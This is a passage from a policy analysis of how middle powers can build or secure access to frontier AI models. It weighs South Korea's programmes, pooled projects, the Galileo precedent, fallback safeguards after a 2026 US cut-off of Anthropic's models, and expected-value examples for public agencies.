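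The ministry kept the contest and added a second programme. From March 2027, the state plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in a frontier model that can compete with the leading Chinese open-weight ones. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won of this will buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and the rest will buy training data. Private companies must match the state's money. The programme is in addition to the 21.3 trillion won that the president announced for AI, chips and data centres in 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*.

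South Korea's purchase is large, but it falls short of the computing power used at the frontier. If each new chip does the work of ten H100s, the purchase equals 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI used about that many for Grok 4, released in July 2025. South Korea would get more from the same computing power because training methods have improved since then. But the state's $3.5 billion is only slightly more than Anthropic now spends on computing in a month.

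South Korean critics doubt the plan for different reasons. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University, who expects companies and public bodies to choose the stronger model if the new programme succeeds, leaving the contest's winners with little purpose. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to say what it is aiming for and by when, since "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". The lawmaker Han Dong-hoon rejected the excuse that the field had changed, writing that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the contest began and that South Korea had lacked a strategy.

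### Should a middle power try?

The United States Studies Centre, at the University of Sydney, argues that Australia should not build its own frontier model, because the cost is prohibitive and the country has few natural advantages. It adds that none of the governments that have paid for domestic models has matched the leading American or Chinese models. It says Australia should instead invest in minerals, data centres and specialised data, and lobby the US government for early access to the best models.

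Lobbying can be slow. Australia had to wait two months for access to Mythos Preview, which the centre presents as a problem, and it was one for cyber defence. But a model built in Australia would probably have been much more than two months behind, so the delay isn't a reason to build one.

The best evidence on the other side comes from China, and it suggests that a developer can get close to the frontier without American budgets or revenue. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, spent $312 million in the first half of 2025, including $183 million on computing for research and training, Epoch AI reports from the company's listing documents. Its revenue was $27 million. About a year later, its GLM-5.2 was roughly six months behind the American leaders on general tests. Epoch AI also finds that China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic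 do.

Z.ai's costs have surely risen since then, but Australia or Sweden could afford $600 million a year. Finding the people would be harder. Z.ai recruits in a country with several strong competitors, whose engineers read each other's published work and change employers. Still, Z.ai's accounts weaken the claim that South Korea's contest proves the task impossible. In the first round, South Korea divided $136 million among five teams, about $27 million each. The teams also had their own money, but no middle power has yet tried giving one good team several hundred million dollars a year.

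Supporters also say that a national champion doesn't have to match the frontier to be worth having. Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's science minister, makes this case for the original contest. He argued that industry needs models suited to each field in cost, speed and security, rather than a huge frontier model for every task (Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The French company Mistral is the obvious European example. Its models are tied with Google's Gemma as the second most common foundation for the national model projects that CNAS tracks, and France's armed forces use them on French infrastructure. Chatham House notes that Mistral criticises the "religious" pursuit of human-level AI while advertising itself as a frontier company.

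In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion, an enormous sum for a European start-up, in a round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Anthropic would spend that much on computing in under three weeks at its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026. Mistral can serve customers who want a European supplier, but it needs either much more money or much cheaper methods to compete at the frontier.

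South Korea has partly escaped the trap that Leicht describes, in which a government keeps protecting a weak champion. Within 15 months of starting the contest, officials said publicly that its goals had become harder to reach, and South Koreans can still use ChatGPT and Claude. But the government responded to a disappointing programme by keeping it and starting a much larger one, the kind of escalation Leicht worries about. The government will be in the trap if it starts telling hospitals and schools to use the winning model whether or not it suits them. A state can guard against this by promising at the start that nobody will have to use the champion's product.

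### One model for several countries

Some people want middle powers to pay for one model together. Martin Tisné's proposed non-aligned movement would build open AI jointly, and Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend pooled regional capability. If ten countries each paid $1 billion a year, the project would have slightly more than Anthropic spent in total in 2025. This $10 billion is a quarter of what Anthropic now spends on computing alone, but about 15 times what Z.ai was spending when it filed its accounts.

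Smaller joint projects already exist. European institutions are building a family of open models for the continent's languages, and a programme in Singapore makes models for Southeast Asian ones. These projects share the work of collecting text, which is easy to divide. A frontier project is harder to divide because it works best with one set of managers and most of the chips in one place. Governments usually want their own companies to get work in proportion to what they pay. The European Space Agency awards contracts on roughly that basis, but an AI project run the same way could be delayed by a year while its members negotiate over who gets the data centre.

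Members would also depend on one another. Britain helped pay for Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, and lost its place in the system's encrypted service for governments when it left the EU. Sharing a model can be less risky than sharing a satellite system, because every member can keep a full copy of the weights. A country that fell out with its partners could go on using the current version, though it wouldn't get the next one.

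### The Galileo precedent

Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, is the best-known case of allies duplicating an American technology because they could not be sure of keeping access to it. The Global Positioning System (GPS) was free and excellent, but Washington could deny the signal in a crisis. Galileo began offering initial services in December 2016.

Woodward and Rogoyski think the parallel between GPS and frontier AI is close. When one state controls something the whole world depends on, even its allies will pay to duplicate it, because they can never fully trust its assurances. They consider the problem worse for AI. The American government owns GPS, so an ally knows whom to negotiate with, whereas AI models belong to private companies that answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government. The June 2026 order also gave governments a stronger reason to duplicate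 than Europe had with GPS, since it actually cut off allied users.

Galileo also shows that a backup can be worth its cost even if people rarely need it. Most modern phones use GPS and Galileo together. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, most users didn't notice because their devices relied on the other systems. A ministry that can switch between a foreign model and a domestic one has similar protection if the domestic model is good enough for the work.

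The comparison with Galileo fails because frontier models go out of date much faster than satellites. Galileo took well over a decade to build, but the delay did little harm because finding a position on a map was the same task in 2016 as in 2002. A satellite can do that task for ten years or more after launch. If a country takes two years to build a gigawatt data centre, Epoch AI's trend implies that the computing power used to train a frontier model will grow about 25-fold in that time. The country would then have to pay for another model almost as soon as it had finished the first.

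A national model's lag behind the frontier matters more for some tasks than others. Translating a canton's confidential files is a fairly fixed task, so a model that does it well this year will still do it well in five years. A state that doesn't trust the free models can reasonably build its own for work like that. In cyber defence, attackers' models keep improving, so a national model a year behind the frontier would be a poor substitute for access to a better one.

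## Can a country use foreign frontier models and still withstand losing them?

For most work, a government that keeps a tested replacement ready can lose a foreign model and carry on with somewhat worse AI. But for work that only the best models can do, a country needs a promise of continued access, and no producer state appears to have made one that it couldn't easily break.

### What each safeguard prevents

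Woodward and Rogoyski propose that governments list the loss of a foreign model in their national risk registers and that operators of critical infrastructure plan for it. Each organisation would use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and keep an open-weight fallback, ideally in a domestic data centre. Staff would regularly test the switch to the fallback, and contracts would include notice periods where suppliers agree to them. Governments would also negotiate access with each other. With these measures in place, a country would still have AI after a withdrawal like the one in June 2026, though it would be less capable.

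| Safeguard | What it protects against | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | A price rise, a bankruptcy or an order to one company | An order to every company in the same country |
| Software that can switch models | Weeks of rebuilding after a model disappears | Work for which no other model is good enough |
| Stored open weights and machines to run them | Any foreign cut-off, including one that blocks downloads | The growing gap as the stored model ages |
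| Licensed model on domestic machines | A sudden shutdown, and foreign access to data | New versions and the renewal of the licence |
| Rehearsed failover | A fallback that turns out not to work | Abilities that the fallback lacks |
| Notice clause | A supplier's own decision to retire or change a model | A government order that takes effect at once |
| Agreement between governments | A restriction that the producer state has promised not to impose | A producer state that breaks its promise |

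Having several suppliers protects a country less than it seems to, because one order can cut off several of them at once. In June, customers who used Anthropic's models through different cloud platforms all lost access, because the order applied to Anthropic on every cloud. A second American developer would have helped, since OpenAI's and Google's models stayed available. But suppose a country has an 8% chance each year of losing only its main supplier and a 2% chance of losing every American model. A second American supplier would protect it against the first risk but not the second, which would probably be a longer and more deliberate cut-off.

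Switching to another model is easy for summaries and translations but harder for agents, because instructions that work well with Claude may work poorly with Kimi, and other programs may be built to read answers in one model's format. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in June some businesses stopped mid-task because they had built the withdrawn models into their production work. Chatham House warns that this kind of lock-in can build up unnoticed, and recommends that governments buy only AI products that work with several suppliers' systems.

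A country also needs to download its fallback model before the emergency, because a foreign government can close a download site as easily as an online service. Storing the weights is cheap, since even Kimi K3's fit on an ordinary hard drive. Getting enough machines to run the model is harder. On the day of a cut-off, every ministry would want them, and renting more abroad would be hard because every other affected country would be trying to do the same. A government should therefore decide in advance which services get computing power first.

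Notice clauses would not have helped in June. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), so Anthropic could not have given its customers 90 days' warning even if their contracts required it. The clauses are useful against ordinary commercial decisions, such as Moonshot's plan to retire its K2 models, and such decisions are much more common than government orders.

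The best way for a country to keep a closed model running is to license a copy and host it on domestic machines. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* argues that American control is strongest while an American company hosts the model. Domestic hosting weakens that control, but the essay points out that a supplier can retain some of it after delivery through updates, monitoring and rules on permitted use. A buyer should check that the copy can run without regular permission from the supplier's servers.

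### What the safeguards cost

Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for what a country without a frontier developer can realistically buy:

| What the country buys | Indicative cost |
|---|---|
| Domestic machines to run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Legal control over data, and the power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal and administrative work |
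| An open-weight model adapted to the national language | Single-digit millions of dollars per model |
| Independent testing of models, and training for the people who run them | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

The range for machines is plausible. At $30,000 each, $100 million buys about 3,300 chips, enough for around 50 installations of the size Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, not counting the cost of buildings and electricity. The $100 million is about 3% of what the South Korean government plans to spend on building a frontier model.

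If a finance ministry cuts the testing budget to save money, there may be nobody left to judge whether the fallback is good enough. In *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership* (2026), Ren Ito, a co-founder of the Japanese company Sakana AI, argues that governments can't leave this judgement to foreign companies or governments.

Britain already has much of this list in place or under way. It has committed £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030, it has two respected agencies that test models, and a group of British companies is building a national open-weight model. But its main public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, a small fraction of what a frontier training cluster needs. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic, because it can't secure continued access to American models on its own.

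Poorer countries may have better uses for the money. Attackers using AI still mostly exploit basic weaknesses, so Woodward and Rogoyski think spending on ordinary security almost certainly buys more protection today than training a model. Ordinary security is probably also a better use of money than a large fallback system in a country whose government barely uses AI yet.

### Products sold as sovereignty

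Many governments will buy these safeguards from the companies they are trying to depend on less. Meinhardt and colleagues found that the sovereignty products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on the seller. Stanford HAI, which published the study, receives funding from all of these companies except OpenAI, so it had no financial reason to be harsh.

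Nvidia sells "AI factories", ready-made data centres with chips, networking and software. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported one by June 2026, including Ecuador, Armenia and Vietnam. An AI factory protects a country against an order like the one in June, because it can run open-weight models that no American company controls. But the country then depends on Nvidia. Moving to AMD's or Intel's chips would require rewriting a lot of code, and an export ban on Nvidia's chips would stop the country from expanding or replacing its machines.

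OpenAI's programme for foreign governments offers less protection. The company had 18 such arrangements by June, about half involving data centres under its Stargate project. Meinhardt and colleagues expect Stargate centres to serve only OpenAI's own models. If so, an American order to OpenAI could leave a country with working chips but no model it was allowed to run on them, at least until the operator installed another.

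Buying from local companies doesn't fully remove a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. Sovereign Australia AI, for example, sells computing power and models for Australian users but relies on Nvidia's chips. Meinhardt and colleagues still think such products can be worth buying because they often give a country more control over its data and a wider choice of suppliers.

A government can test these claims before it signs a contract. It can ask the seller to disconnect the system from all outside services for a month, and then load a competitor's model on it. A system that passes both tests will probably keep working if it loses its supplier. If the seller refuses, the government should assume the system would fail.

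### Four national strategies

Chatham House sets out four strategies for middle powers, and each would affect a cut-off differently.

A country can specialise by becoming indispensable in one part of the AI supply chain. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Chatham House suggests trading this kind of strength for guaranteed long-term access to models.

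A country can align with one superpower in return for better access, as the United Arab Emirates has with the United States. Chatham House says such deals should be in writing and state the conditions under which either side may suspend them. It acknowledges that alignment is a bet on the superpower remaining willing and able to provide access.

Countries can buy computing power together and negotiate as a group, which makes it harder for a superpower to isolate one of them.

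Finally, a country can reduce the risk by using AI from several foreign suppliers, along with domestic systems where independence matters most. Japan uses American models and Nvidia chips but also invests in Japanese-language models for government services. Chatham House recommends setting aside money and negotiating with alternative suppliers in advance, so a country can replace its main supplier quickly.

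Only hedging would have kept services running on 12 June. Users in the Emirates, the Netherlands and the rest of the EU lost the models along with everyone else. The other strategies could make Washington less likely to issue such an order, or quicker to lift it, but they work slowly. If the Netherlands stopped ASML from servicing machines in American chip factories, the damage would probably build up over months, while Washington could retaliate at once.

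Researchers disagree about whether countries should use this kind of leverage. Woodward and Rogoyski want countries to use it when negotiating for access. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns against using it to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. Brookings' advice seems better for a small country, which would usually lose a contest of threats with Washington. Even so, the Dutch government hardly needs to make threats, because American officials already know that a Dutch company makes the machines.

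The strategies can also conflict. Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure the supply of minerals, chips and AI systems, and its 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. Brookings describes a draft letter from the US State Department, which Reuters reported on in August. The draft said that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Its immediate target was a rival Chinese organisation, but it did not name China, so it could also cover a joint project by Japan, South Korea and Europe. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. If it becomes policy, a country might have to choose between aligning with the United States and sharing with its neighbours.

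### Has any country secured a promise of access?

Woodward and Rogoyski compare assured access with the arrangements countries use for energy and defence supplies. They recommend published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies, and remedies if the producer state breaks its commitments. The Pentagon already has similar arrangements with Sweden, Britain and other partners, which let each side ask for priority on urgent defence orders.

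No publicly known agreement appears to do the same for frontier models, and none would have survived the June order. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls, it kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The EU had joined Pax Silica only the week before, so joining an American supply initiative doesn't bring access to American models. In November, the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technology and supply networks, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), but that agreement addresses risks involving China rather than an American cut-off.

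The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, came closest to testing a promise of this kind. Commission officials flew to San Francisco in late May to negotiate access to Mythos. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes an agreement reached in early June, but an ENISA spokesperson told reporters, "It’s been offered but the conditions are still being ..." (The Next Web). The Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access.

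A signed contract with Anthropic would have made no difference. ENISA got Mythos 5 about three months late and only for defensive work, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive.

Britain's experience in the autumn is even more discouraging, because its AI Security Institute already worked closely with the American companies. In late September, the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and others to stop giving the institute their new models, arguing that Americans should test American systems first. The companies did not object, and Anthropic limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant (2026), a Russian newspaper citing British and American reports. About two weeks later, the White House reversed its request (Butcher, 2026, *UK to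 call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Britain, a close ally, could evidently get the decision reversed quickly, but it had no agreement that prevented Washington from making it.

American companies cannot promise more while the White House decides who gets early access to their new models. Even American businesses struggle to understand its list of trusted partners, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

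Only a promise from the US government could therefore have held in June. To exempt Swedish hospitals, for example, Anthropic would also have needed a way to tell which of its users were Swedish hospitals. A partner country could solve this by giving the supplier a list of verified public bodies, which would have separate accounts that stay on when the supplier turns off the rest.

An American promise of continued access would be weak if it took the form of an ordinary licence exception, because export rules let the Commerce Department suspend those without notice. A stronger promise would require consultation before a suspension, limit how long the suspension could last and let the partner country's public bodies keep using the previous version of the model. An American president is unlikely to give up the power to stop a dangerous model, but might accept limits on how that power is used.

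The German Marshall Fund suggests a transatlantic working group where governments could settle disputes over AI export controls. This would help an allied agency waiting months for access, but would be much less useful in the first 90 minutes of an emergency.

### Could Anthropic move to Europe?

Austria's government proposed a more ambitious solution. In a letter it released on 28 June, Alexander Pröll, its state secretary for digitalisation, asked the European Commission to explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union", offering the company legal certainty, market access and capital (Reuters, *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*). Matthias Mieves, a German Social Democrat, had proposed something similar earlier in the year, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon (DW).

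Pröll did not explain whether he meant a subsidiary, a data arrangement, an investment or something looser, according to The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026), and he acknowledged that people would doubt it was feasible. The answer matters a great deal, because most versions would have failed in June:

- A European office or subsidiary would have lost access too, since the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees.
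- A European data centre would have kept running, but it could not legally have served Europeans.
- A European shareholder could not have authorised Anthropic to ignore American law.
- Moving the whole company would require exporting its weights, which Washington could forbid. American export rules also follow American technology abroad, so the existing models would remain under American control after the move.

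The Decoder objects that real sovereignty requires Europe to build its own AI infrastructure. That is a fair criticism of the proposal as a long-term plan, although infrastructure alone would not give Europe a frontier model. The more immediate problem is that Pröll wanted to negotiate with Anthropic, but the US government decides on foreign access.

A smaller version could still be worthwhile. A European operator could run a licensed copy of Claude for hospitals, ministries and power companies, under a published American licence that covers updates. This would combine domestic hosting with an agreement between governments, without requiring Anthropic to move.

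### A worked example

A government might compare its options with a simple calculation. It scores each option in arbitrary units relative to using only a domestic substitute, which scores zero.

Suppose a frontier model brings a country a benefit of 10 a year, and there is a 10% chance each year that the country is cut off from it. An unprepared country loses 60 in a cut-off, because work stops while staff look for a replacement. A country with a fallback loses only 10, but keeping the fallback ready costs 2 a year.

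| Choice | Benefit | Cost of fallback | Expected loss from a cut-off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reliance | 10 | 0 | 10% of 60 = 6 | 4 |
| Reliance with a fallback | 10 | 2 | 10% of 10 = 1 | 7 |
| Declining | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On these numbers, the country should use the frontier model and pay for the fallback. Declining the model is better only if its benefit is below 3, the sum of the fallback's cost and the remaining expected loss.

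The result holds across a wide range of cut-off probabilities. With a benefit of 10, a fallback is worth buying if the chance of a cut-off is above 4% a year, and declining foreign models beats relying on them with a fallback only if that chance is above 80%. Without a fallback, declining becomes the better choice at about 17%, so a government that refuses to pay for one has a much stronger reason to decline.

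The fallback also has to work. If nobody has tested it and it fails half the time, the average loss from a cut-off is 35 and the result drops from 7 to 4.5, which is hardly better than having no fallback. A realistic rehearsal would switch off the foreign model for a working day, without warning most of the staff, and measure how many tasks the fallback completes and how many mistakes it makes.

### What the example leaves out

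The calculation treats the chance of a cut-off and the resulting loss as fixed, but dependence may raise both. After some years, staff may have forgotten how to do the work without the model, and a foreign government may see more to gain from threatening a cut-off. If the chance rises to 20% and the loss with a fallback rises to 40, the result is 10 − 2 − 8 = 0, no better than declining the model. The result would be 6 if only the chance rose and 4 if only the loss rose. A government should therefore repeat the calculation every year with figures from its own rehearsals.

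A fallback might also make a cut-off less likely. Ito argues that a country that can switch easily between models is harder to coerce, since withdrawing one of them achieves little. His company sells such a system and would benefit from this argument. If being able to switch halved the chance of a cut-off to 5%, the result would rise to 7.5. The argument is sound for deliberate pressure, but it does not apply to what happened in June, when Washington was not trying to coerce anyone.

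An average also doesn't account for when the loss happens. If a cut-off is most likely during a war or a trade dispute, the country would lose the model when it has the least time to adapt. A government might also reasonably refuse a small chance of disaster even if the expected benefit of taking the risk is positive, for the same reason people insure their houses.

Nobody can put a convincing price on a patient's death, a leaked list of informants, or living with another state's power to switch off public services. Parliament can set limits on such risks instead of trying to price them. It could, for example, forbid any system whose sudden failure could kill someone unless staff have shown that they can work without it.

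### A tax office, a hospital network and a cyber-defence agency

Most of a tax office's work is routine, and a cheap model does it nearly as well as a frontier one. Suppose the frontier model's benefit to the office is only 2, and relying on it with a fallback would cost 3. The office should then run an open-weight model on domestic machines.

That everyday model then serves as a fallback at no extra cost. A team that examines the accounts of multinational companies could add a frontier model if the team's gain from it exceeds 1, the remaining expected loss. Because tax records are confidential, the team would need to use licensed hosting or remove names and figures first. If it lost the frontier model, some investigations would take longer, but people would still get their refunds.

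Whether a hospital network can withstand losing a foreign model depends on whether the tasks it uses the model for can wait. Appointment letters and most summaries of records can wait, so hospitals could use a foreign model for these, with the usual protection for patients' data. Brookings includes hospitals among the systems where the operator's identity and legal jurisdiction may matter more than price.

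Hospitals can't delay deciding which scans a doctor should read first. Suppose a cut-off would do 300 points of harm without a fallback and 50 with one, and that the fallback itself subtracts 6 points because doctors have to test it thoroughly on their own patients. If the benefit is 10, relying on the foreign model scores −1 with a fallback and −20 without one. The network should decline the foreign model for this task unless the benefit is more than 11. It could instead use a smaller model that runs inside the hospital.

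Hospitals already practise working without electronic records in case their computers fail. They can practise working without AI in the same way, which would also help doctors keep skills they might otherwise lose. A regional network should rehearse with all its hospitals together, because a foreign order to cut off access would affect them all at once. One hospital could not then count on borrowing its neighbour's machines.

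A cyber-defence agency gains the most from frontier models, and a fallback replaces the least of what it would lose. Open-weight models can sort alerts, review ordinary code and help decide which updates to install first, but they are much weaker at the hardest work. Woodward and Rogoyski call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity". Suppose frontier models give the agency 40 points of benefit, and a cut-off would do 60 points of harm without a fallback or 45 with one. With a 10% chance of a cut-off and 2 points deducted for maintaining the fallback, the agency scores 34 without a fallback and 33.5 with one. It should probably keep the fallback anyway because, like armed forces, it also needs a model for secret code that can't leave its own machines.

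A cyber-defence agency would make a serious mistake by declining access to a foreign frontier model, because it would keep much of the benefit after losing the model, whereas a tax office would stop benefiting that day. If the model finds a flaw in a power company's network and engineers repair it, the repair remains. The agency should therefore scan its most important systems as soon as it gets access, and store the results in its own country.

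ENISA's three-month wait was harmful for the same reason, since each week without the model left flaws that someone else could find first. A government with limited influence in Washington should use it to get its cyber-defence agency early and reliable access to the newest models, and let its other offices rely on fallbacks.
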